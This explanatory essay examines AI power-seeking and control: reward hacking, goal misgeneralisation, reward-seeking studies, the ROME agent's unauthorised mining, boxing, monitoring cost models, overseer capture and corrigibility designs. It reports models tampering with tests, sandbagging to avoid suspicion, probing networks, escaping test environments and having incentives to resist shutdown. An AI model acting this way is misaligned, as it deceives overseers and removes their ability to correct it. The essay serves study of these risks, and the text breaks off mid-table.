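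At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. Their software included a default instruction that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation or power. In late April the researchers removed this instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life, and self-started activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged on its own. They saw no attempts to bypass containment, but people controlled the budgets and could stop any agent. The agents' interest in survival is weak evidence that the models already had this goal, because the researchers had organised each agent around its own persistence.

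## How can training produce goals that nobody chose?

A system can acquire goals in training that nobody chose, unlike the agents on the open internet, which researchers deliberately built around survival. The formal results about power-seeking mostly rely on counting goals or drawing them at random, but no developer produces a system that way. A real agent's behavior depends on what its training has taught it to pursue and avoid.

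When the plans most likely to complete a hard task all break some limit, whether an agent chooses one of them depends on its training. The task determines only which plans exist and how likely each is to work. Suppose the best forbidden plan works 90% of the time and the best permitted plan 70%. An agent that picks whichever plan is most likely to work will choose the forbidden one. An agent that rules out forbidden plans first will choose the permitted one and accept a success rate 20 points lower.

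Training can instil the wrong goal if the reward measures the wrong thing, or if the reward is correct but another goal earns just as much of it during training.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

A reward has to be something a computer or a hired rater can score, and this is rarely exactly what the designers want. This mismatch is called reward misspecification. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and then turns his food, water and daughter to gold.

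Suppose a developer wants programs that work but rewards a model for passing automatic tests. Over many thousands of attempts, the model occasionally changes the tests instead of fixing the program, perhaps by accident. Those attempts get full marks, so training makes the model more likely to change the tests again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

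Thorstad recounts some older cases. One agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

Designers could fix both of these rewards quickly. Research reports and large pieces of software are much harder to score, because work that only looks good can get the same marks as work that is good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most of the misbehaviour of current models to how training grades tasks that are hard to check. But the post leaves open how much of the misbehaviour would remain if developers perfected the grading.

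### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) put an agent in a maze with keys and chests. The designers wanted the agent to open chests, so they rewarded it for each one it opened. It earned nothing for collecting keys, which it needed only to open the chests.

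The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it could use every key it found. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

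*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses some mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, and others with 10 keys and 3 chests. If each key opens one chest, an agent that values only chests and an agent that values keys and chests equally would both do best in the first kind of maze by collecting all 3 keys and opening 3 chests. Training on those mazes alone could not have distinguished the two goals. In the second kind, the agent that values only chests needs just 3 keys, while the other gains by collecting all 10.

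| Maze | Values chests only | Values keys as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests | takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests | takes 10 keys, opens 3 chests |

In the first maze, the agents differ only in the order of their actions, because the one that seeks keys picks them up a little too early. Their rewards are nearly the same, so training barely favors the agent the designers wanted.

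Keys matter to the argument about power because they are a resource. Collecting them began as a subgoal for opening chests, but the trained agent then behaved as if it wanted keys for their own sake. If the same thing happened with computing time or access to other machines, an agent might keep collecting them long after it had enough for its task. Sharadin's point that a buyer of gum has no use for a million dollars would not apply to an agent that had come to want money for its own sake.

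More varied training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When the coin appeared at random places in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. This worked because the coin and the end of the level were in different places in some of the training levels. More variety will not help with a goal that always coincides with the intended one during training. Pleasing the grader may be such a goal, since every scored task has a grader.

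### Do language models want high scores?

In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that current training does instil this goal. Christiano co-invented the method of training language models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An introduction to the lectures, published by Christiano and Wiblin, summarises his claim: current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), paraphrases him as expecting models to want high scores by default and to carry this over from training into the real world.

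Cheating alone does not show that a model's goal is a high score. The model may be repeating a trick that once earned reward, without representing the grader at all. To test whether a high score is the goal, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. These versions had been through training for capability but not for safety. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two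 preferences. Both copies then took the same test, and the researchers measured

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader is said to reward it − rate when the grader is said to reward the opposite

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested. In one trial, GPT-5.5 did treat such a prompt as a test and sided with the user.

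In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

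The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop the model used. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. So the extra training did not simply make the model more obedient to whoever the documents mentioned.

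The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted completion barely raised that rate. The 9% figure is more informative because it shows how much of the model's honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward. The size of the trend varied between tests, and the released o3 had further training that these versions lacked.

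*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes a simple case in which a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In a related study, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their work would be graded during part of their capability training.

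These results support Christiano's claim about some models in some settings. They do not show whether such a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. The results also do not show what the model would do in a job with no grader, and so no approval to seek.

### Does cheating lead to other misbehaviour?

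Learning to cheat on programming tests would be more worrying if it made a model behave worse in general, not just on those tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that recent evidence suggests reward hacking, which includes this kind of cheating, generalises widely.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found more mixed results. Working at the UK's AI Security Institute, they tried to reproduce, with open models, an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests. They trained four models on competition programming problems that had three known ways to pass without solving them. Some models' prompts described the cheats and included an instruction not to use them. Other models learned about the cheats beforehand from about 70,000 invented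 documents.

Every model with the cheats in its prompt learned to cheat under most training settings. The researchers then ran six tests for other misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague or disrupting a system that monitored the model. The table gives some of the runs with the worst results.

| Model | Source of the cheats | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
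| Olmo 7B, run 1 | documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

One test accounts for most of the effect in the Olmo models. The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in their random starting point, yet one framed a colleague far more often than the other. Factors other than cheating may also have contributed. In two of the four models, reading the documents raised average misbehaviour before any training by reward. A comparison model given the same training with the cheats disabled also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but misbehaved significantly less than before on the other tests.

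Cheating can spread to other behavior, but not reliably. A model that does not become generally malicious may still pursue high scores more strongly. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and its average grader gap on coding style rose from 33 points to 86. This matters for instrumental convergence because a system that pursues a high score has a reason to interfere with whatever produces the score, even if the system isn't malicious.

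### What happens when developers penalise cheating

A penalty for cheating in training applies only when someone detects the cheating. Suppose honest work succeeds 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success or undetected cheating, 0 for failure and −1 for detected cheating. If the checks catch 60% of crude cheating, its average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, less than the 0.3 for honest work. If they catch only 10% of careful cheating, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training will then discourage crude cheating but encourage careful cheating, provided the model ever tries the careful kind.

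A harsher penalty helps if the checks can distinguish cheating from honest work, but the accuracy of the checks matters most. With a penalty of −10, careful cheating earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so honest work is better again. But if the checks also wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts, honest work earns 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 10 ≈ −0.22, which is less than careful cheating earns.

Christiano and Wiblin's introduction reports that models already sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. In El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano says that rewarding good results encourages both rampant cheating and massive efforts to cover it up. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted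 a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case does not show that penalties taught the model to conceal its cheating.

Training that stops misbehaviour may still leave the goal behind it intact. A model whose goal is approval can learn that graders punish lying in one kind of situation, and still lie in others. In earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

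In another approach, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may cheat, so that cheating no longer means defying an instruction. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects, and Redwood Research says it and similar techniques have not solved the problem in practice. Christiano also doubts that his own invention, training on human feedback, will be enough. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says it is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point".

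### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

At least one agent has reportedly gathered resources during training without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model, on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. The team then checked the training records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

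The agent had probed the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The team concluded that training by reward can produce such behaviour spontaneously, and called it an instrumental side effect.

The ROME incident doesn't fit the theory of instrumental goals well. In Bostrom's theory, an agent takes resources because they help it achieve its final goal, but mining didn't help ROME with its tasks, and nobody has identified another goal that it served. Training may have reinforced the mining by accident, since it often strengthens everything an agent did in a successful attempt, including actions that didn't contribute to the success. The model may also have got the idea of mining from its training text and code. The incident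 is good evidence that agents can take resources nobody offered them, but much weaker evidence that they do so as part of a plan.

The team responded by writing tasks with hidden security problems and training ROME on examples of agents handling them safely. This treats the behaviour as a gap in the model's learning that more examples could fill.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from stories about Midas and keys. Rewards could go badly wrong if designers had to write goals as crude formulas, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. But people can give a language model its goal in ordinary words, and he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand them less well than today's models do. He draws on the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand morality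 well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal.

Thorstad makes a similar argument about goal misgeneralisation. A small agent trained only on mazes may learn to pursue keys for their own sake, but a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to, because broader experience narrows the range of mistakes, as it does in people. Any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be wrong. He adds that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree needed for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

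This is partly convincing. The variety in training that fixed the CoinRun agent is a small example of the narrowing he describes, and a model that understands ordinary speech is unlikely to give everyone tumours because it misread a request to cure cancer. But by the time a finished model receives an instruction in words, training by reward has already shaped how it will treat that instruction, and the reward is still a number even when another language model produces it.

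Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests. It said no, because the game gives points for chests and not for keys. That is the right answer, but a model that cared only about points would give it too. If the game had mistakenly given points for keys, the same reasoning would have led it to hoard them.

Other evidence shows models breaking rules they understand. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers cheated on its tasks despite showing that they knew users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. In an interview with Persuasion, Nate Soares, co-author of the theorems about resources, describes users' reports of an AI that changed the tests, admitted its mistake, and then did it again and tried to hide it. Golechha and colleagues trained models with prompts that described the cheats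 and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to cheat anyway. Late versions of o3 sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going against what their developers wanted, and went ahead.

A model that understands a rule can follow it, but training determines how much weight the model gives the rule against a high score. This understanding can also make misbehaviour harder to catch. The model that spoiled its own perfect score had to know what its evaluators would find suspicious, and an agent that knew only mazes could not have worked that out.

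The o3 versions had no safety training and the Olmo models are small, so their results show what scoring can produce when little else counteracts it. METR's examples are harder to dismiss because they involve frontier models. Thorstad is right that cheating on a test is a long way from disempowering humanity, and none of these models showed any sign of pursuing that. But his reply depends on capable models acting on what they understand, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that some of them don't when a score is at stake.

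## Do limits placed around a system change what it tries to do?

Developers who can't be sure what goals training has given a system can still restrict what it can do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this capability control and contrasted it with motivation selection, which means shaping what the system wants. Capability control can greatly change an agent's plans, but it leaves the agent's final goal unchanged.

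### Restricting a system or shaping its motives

*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, describes four main kinds of capability control, including boxing, stunting and tripwires. Boxing reduces contact between an AI and the outside world, but it is hard to remove every small interaction, and an AI with no contact at all would be useless. Stunting gives the AI less information or weaker hardware, but a strong AI may infer a lot from very little. Tripwires are tests that the AI doesn't know about and that trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary.

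Incentives, the remaining kind, give the AI a reason to cooperate, for example through rewards that people control. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, mention two weaknesses that Bostrom saw in this. The AI might not trust people to hand over the reward, or it might worry that they wouldn't notice when it had earned one.

Motivation selection also comes in four kinds, according to *Motivation selection method*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Developers could write rules or ethical principles into the AI (direct specification), teach it to keep within certain constraints (domesticity), or give it a procedure for working out better moral rules than their own (indirect normativity). They could also enhance a system whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human brain (augmentation). A domesticated agent and a boxed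 one might behave identically for years, but only the boxed one would have a reason to exploit a flaw in its confinement.

Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement. Good behaviour inside a box is weak evidence about motives, since an agent like his pi calculator might cooperate only while doing so produced the most digits. In a TED talk (transcript published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk), he said that an AI's values have to match ours in every new situation it might meet, as well as in familiar ones where people can easily check. But he doesn't treat limiting an AI's capabilities and shaping its values as rival approaches. In the passage that *Superintelligence 14* quotes from his book, he asks which set of methods is best in a given situation. Haider goes further than Bostrom and argues that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible.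 He defines complete control as people being able to fully predict what the AI does and the AI meeting every safety requirement. By that definition nobody has complete control of large ordinary software either, so the claim leaves open how much partial control is worth.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had made a blunter case against boxing in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. In a year, the masters would get through only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about half a minute. Vinge had little doubt that, given some years, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set him free.

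### An AI that only answers questions

One response is to build an "Oracle AI", which affects the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this idea in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

One difficulty is that people act on a system's answers. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as a sign that a system limited to conversation could still manipulate the people it talks to. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested allowing only yes or no answers. This limits how much the system can communicate, but twenty such answers can still convey any one of about a million messages. Most questions worth asking a superintelligence also don't have a yes or no answer.

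An oracle might also have goals of its own. If its goal were to answer as many questions correctly as possible, more computing power would help, as would some control over which questions people asked. Bostrom proposed building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when they all agreed. That would catch an oracle with an unusual hidden goal, but it would be less effective against a goal they had all picked up from similar training.

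The company with the coding agent could use an oracle too. Staff would ask which lines to change and then make each change by hand. They would be safer, but they would be doing most of the work they bought an agent to avoid.

### How a limit enters the agent's calculation

Suppose the coding agent has to bring the program up to a required score by Friday, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. It succeeds 60% of the time using only the machine it was given, and 90% of the time if it also takes a second machine without permission. Taking the second machine carries an expected loss C, which includes the effort involved and the possible consequences if the staff found out.

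staying inside the limit = 0.6

stepping outside = 0.9 − C

The agent does better by staying within the limit only if C is greater than 0.3. If it cares only about the score, a limit outside its goal affects its choice only by lowering the score it can expect from some plans.

Monitoring raises C. If the staff cancel the result whenever they catch the agent, and the agent has nothing else to lose, stepping outside is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being caught. That is less than 0.6 when p is above one third. Bostrom considers an AI that suspects it is in a simulation and behaves as it thinks the simulators would reward. The suspicion would affect its choices much as p does, but would stop doing so if the AI became confident that nobody was watching.

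Isolation works by making the attempt likely to fail. Suppose a failed attempt to reach the second machine wastes so much time that the agent then has only a 40% chance of meeting its target. If the attempt works one time in four, and detection isn't a concern, trying is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525, so the agent stays where it is. Now suppose it finds a fault in the isolation and expects the attempt to work three times in four. Trying is then worth 0.775, so the agent tries, even though its goal hasn't changed.

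The same limit can hold for one job and fail for the next. On a very hard task, the agent might succeed 10% of the time inside the limit and 80% outside it. The staff would then have to catch it more than seven times in eight for staying inside to be its better option. An agent good enough to succeed 88% of the time inside would have almost nothing to gain from a second machine, and a 3% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. A more capable agent is probably better at getting past a limit, but it also has less need to, at least until people give it harder work.

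This calculation leaves out agents that value respecting the limit. As in the forbidden folder example, a strong enough aversion to breaking the rule (here, anything above 0.3) would keep the agent inside the limit even if C were zero and nobody could ever find out. It also leaves out the effect of limits during training. If developers detect and penalise crossings during training, the limit helps shape the system's lasting goals. However, the previous section's example of careful cheating shows that a penalty can also teach a system to avoid detection.

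### When the limit is a person

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who can override an agent. If an agent regards its goal as settled, the chance that someone will revoke that goal lowers how much of it the agent can expect to achieve. This holds for nearly any goal that doesn't depend on the overseers' welfare. Making an override less likely therefore has some value to the agent, other things being equal. Clark calls this value an "incentive" when the agent can act on it at a net gain and a "regret" when it can't, so good containment turns incentives into regrets.

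Giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't fully solve this. An agent whose goal was human flourishing would have no reason to destroy people, but it could still make itself indispensable or gain influence over the few people who hold the override. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves a million people, and its goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, counted equally. Even if capturing the overseers' decisions destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.001%. By Clark's reasoning, capture would be worthwhile if it recovered more than that share of the goal.

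The result depends on several assumptions that Clark states. Welfare must add up in this simple way, the harm must stay with the overseers, the most the agent could achieve must equal the population's total welfare, and the agent must see no value in being corrected. Much of the argument depends on the last assumption, because an agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them in place. Some of the designs in the next section use this idea. Clark accepts that people dispute how many systems would treat their goals as settled, and writes that direction without magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

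### Can anyone check that a system will do no harm?

Developers might hope to inspect a system and let it act only if it is harmless, rather than rely on barriers or on the system's motives. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no such check can work for a superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that for any program R and input D always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people.

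The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If Harm existed, someone could use it to find out whether a program T stops on an input I. They would write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops, so Harm would return "harmful" exactly when T stops. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

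Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the proof but rejects the usual interpretation of it. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, we can tell that a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops will do no harm. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a clever system would have little reason to run them anyway.

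Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that engineers prove some software safe, as in train scheduling, but only by restricting the programs and inputs they consider. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would be too general for that. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what people will build and how good their methods will get, which computability theory can't settle.

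Although the theorem rules out a procedure that always answers and is never wrong, it allows one that blocks every program it can't clear. Such a procedure would stop a great many harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive rate of error, and those errors could all be false alarms. Time limits also help. If the staff stop every program after a million steps, they can find out whether it reaches a known harmful instruction by running it in isolation for that many steps.

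Real harm rarely consists of a single known instruction, because it depends on how people and other machines respond. A test in isolation can't reproduce all of those responses. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a potentially great source of risk. A machine that nobody ever switches on is perfectly contained, but it is hard to keep a system contained while also getting useful work out of it.

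### Better engineering or borrowed time?

After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argued that the remedy was better engineering. Companies already give each user or program only the access it needs, a practice called "least privilege". They also divide up their networks and use several layers of defence, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything. The article recommends doing the same for agents, as well as monitoring their actions and being able to interrupt them quickly.

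Its account of the incidents fits the cost model fairly well. OpenAI's model apparently recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to finishing its task. Anthropic's models believed they were in an isolated environment, and when a configuration error exposed real systems, they took those systems to be part of the exercise. Making it less worthwhile to cross a boundary doesn't deter an agent that doesn't know it is crossing one. A barrier the model can't get past works in both cases, which is a good argument for the engineers' approach, and it doesn't require anyone to find out a model's real goals.

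Some of Bostrom's reviewers took a similar view years earlier. Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simple ways of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly called control an engineering problem and said that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. If one ever did, he said, they would change its algorithms. His first claim is out of date, but the second has held up better. When ROME mined cryptocurrency during its training, its developers did what Kelly predicted and trained it differently, which they could do because it hadn't stopped them.

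*Superintelligence 13* is more pessimistic about what containment can achieve. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, without giving people a safe way to use its full abilities. Meanwhile, somebody less careful may build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. On this view, containment, like slowing down AI research, only gives people time to look for a solution. The summary concedes that this may be too gloomy, because a contained AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a more stable situation. It also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's view that whether AIs share our values matters less than whether they live under the institutions that keep the peace among people.

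The engineers and the pessimists are partly talking about different systems. Better permissions would probably prevent many failures of the kind seen in 2026, some of which began with an ordinary configuration mistake. But the engineers' own evidence gives some reason to doubt that permissions would contain a system far more capable than the people who set them. Infosecurity Magazine notes that models are getting much faster at finding weaknesses, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. If that continues, the same restrictions will hold a system back for less time each year.

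Governments have begun to take an interest in the simplest limit, a kill switch. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to speed up two AI safety laws that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed, and the work might include developing such a switch. It is easy to picture one for a coding agent on a single machine, but large AI systems often run on many machines in different places. Shutting down the whole system means coordinating all of them, which is even harder if copies of the system have spread across the internet.

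## Can a goal be written so that the system accepts its limits?

Every proposal so far has a known flaw, at least for agents that maximise expected utility. Restrictions placed around an agent don't change its final goal, so some researchers have tried to write goals that would give an agent no reason to bypass restrictions or stop people from switching it off.

### Asking for less

The simplest idea is to ask for a limited amount. Suppose the company asks its coding agent for at least ten lasting repairs by Friday, instead of the highest possible score. Success is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0, so the agent's expected utility is its chance of success. If each repair has a 90% chance of lasting, and the agent can't tell which ones will fail, making more than ten raises its chance of success.

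| Repairs made | Chance that at least ten last |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% |
| 12 | 88.9% |
| 14 | 99.1% |
| 15 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 99.99993% |

The chance never reaches 100%, so the agent keeps working as long as there is anything left to repair. After that it can check its work forever, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Even a safety goal can go wrong this way. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent told to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" might waste resources verifying that ability over and over.

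Penalizing effort gives the agent a reason to stop. If success is worth 1 point and each repair subtracts 0.01, the fourteenth repair is worth making because it adds about 0.025 to the chance of success, but the fifteenth isn't because it adds only 0.007. However, the penalty doesn't discourage harm. Changing the tests may take less effort than repairing the program, which would make cheating more attractive. The agent might also hand the work to a helper program whose effort doesn't count.

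A deadline limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the case for expecting self-preservation by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. D. A. Dalrymple replied in 2022 that you can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow. He proposed goals that cover only a fixed period, so that the agent would prefer to shut down afterwards. But the coding agent already has a Friday deadline, and until then it still has a reason to keep staff from switching it off.

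Another approach is to build a satisficer, which doesn't maximise but accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. Making thirteen repairs would meet that standard, but so would taking over every computer in the building, and the rule doesn't favour the modest plan.

Quantilisation, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, adds a way of choosing. Designers start with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human programmer might come up with. The agent ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the best tenth, say. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans involves taking a machine without permission, at most 1 in 1,000 of the best tenth can do so. In general,

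chance of choosing a kind of plan ≤ its share of ordinary plans / fraction kept

Keeping a smaller fraction of the plans gives better results but a weaker guarantee. If the agent kept only the best 1 in 10,000, every plan left could involve taking a machine. The risk also builds up over repeated choices. An agent that makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a forbidden plan, has about a 63% chance of picking at least one. And if designers collect their ordinary plans from agents that often cheat, many of those plans will involve cheating.

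### Putting a price on shutdown

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues also expect a corrigible agent not to deceive its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to build only agents that are corrigible too. They focus on shutdown because it is the simplest case, and find even this hard to get right.

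Suppose the coding agent gets its usual utility if nobody presses the stop switch, and a fixed utility, c, for shutting down if someone does. It expects 80 points of utility from a week in which nobody presses the switch, and thinks there is a 30% chance that staff will press it. It could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either would take time and leave it with 79 points if nobody pressed the switch.

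leave the switch alone = 0.7 × 80 + 0.3c

prevent shutdown = 0.9 × 79 + 0.1c

cause shutdown = 0.1 × 79 + 0.9c

With c at 0, leaving the switch alone scores 56, preventing shutdown scores 71.1 and causing it scores 7.9, so the agent prevents shutdown. With c at 100, the scores are 86, 81.1 and 97.9, so it causes shutdown. It leaves the switch alone only if c is between 75.5 and about 80.2. If the penalty for interfering were just 0.1 points, the range would shrink to between about 79.6 and 80.0.

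Soares and colleagues prove the general result. An agent that can make shutdown less likely by giving something up will do so if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and one that can make shutdown more likely in the same way will do so if the payoff is high enough. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its own switch might do something harmful to get people to press it. A suitable payoff can also become unsuitable when the agent's prospects change. If the coding agent finds an easy repair on Tuesday and now expects 95 points, a payoff of 80 is too low.

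Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's payoff as its prospects change so that it always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the switch. The agent then has no reason to try to influence the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey shutdown commands took even slightly more work, the agent would leave that feature out.

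Utility indifference has another, stranger flaw, because the agent plans as if nobody will press the switch. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads. Since the agent assumes the switch will stay unpressed, it values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news."

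*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's final goal. Goldstein argues that such an agent would shut itself down if it escaped human control, instead of harming anyone, and that this would also warn people about its abilities. The agent might manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein considers this less serious than it sounds. Another difficulty is that an agent that can shut itself down immediately will do that instead of its job, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes. Designers would have to make shutdown available only through useful work, which means relying on containment again.

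### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to seek a person's judgement. Its goal is to maximise that person's utility, but it is uncertain exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +2 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −1. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which value is right and allows the action only when it is good, the robot's options are worth

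act at once = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

switch off = 0

defer = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

The robot defers because it can learn something useful from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. They prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This benefit requires the person's choice to depend on the action's value. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.4, and the robot would act at once.

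Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 1.2 − 1.6e, so it is better than acting only if e is below 25%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
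|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 25% |
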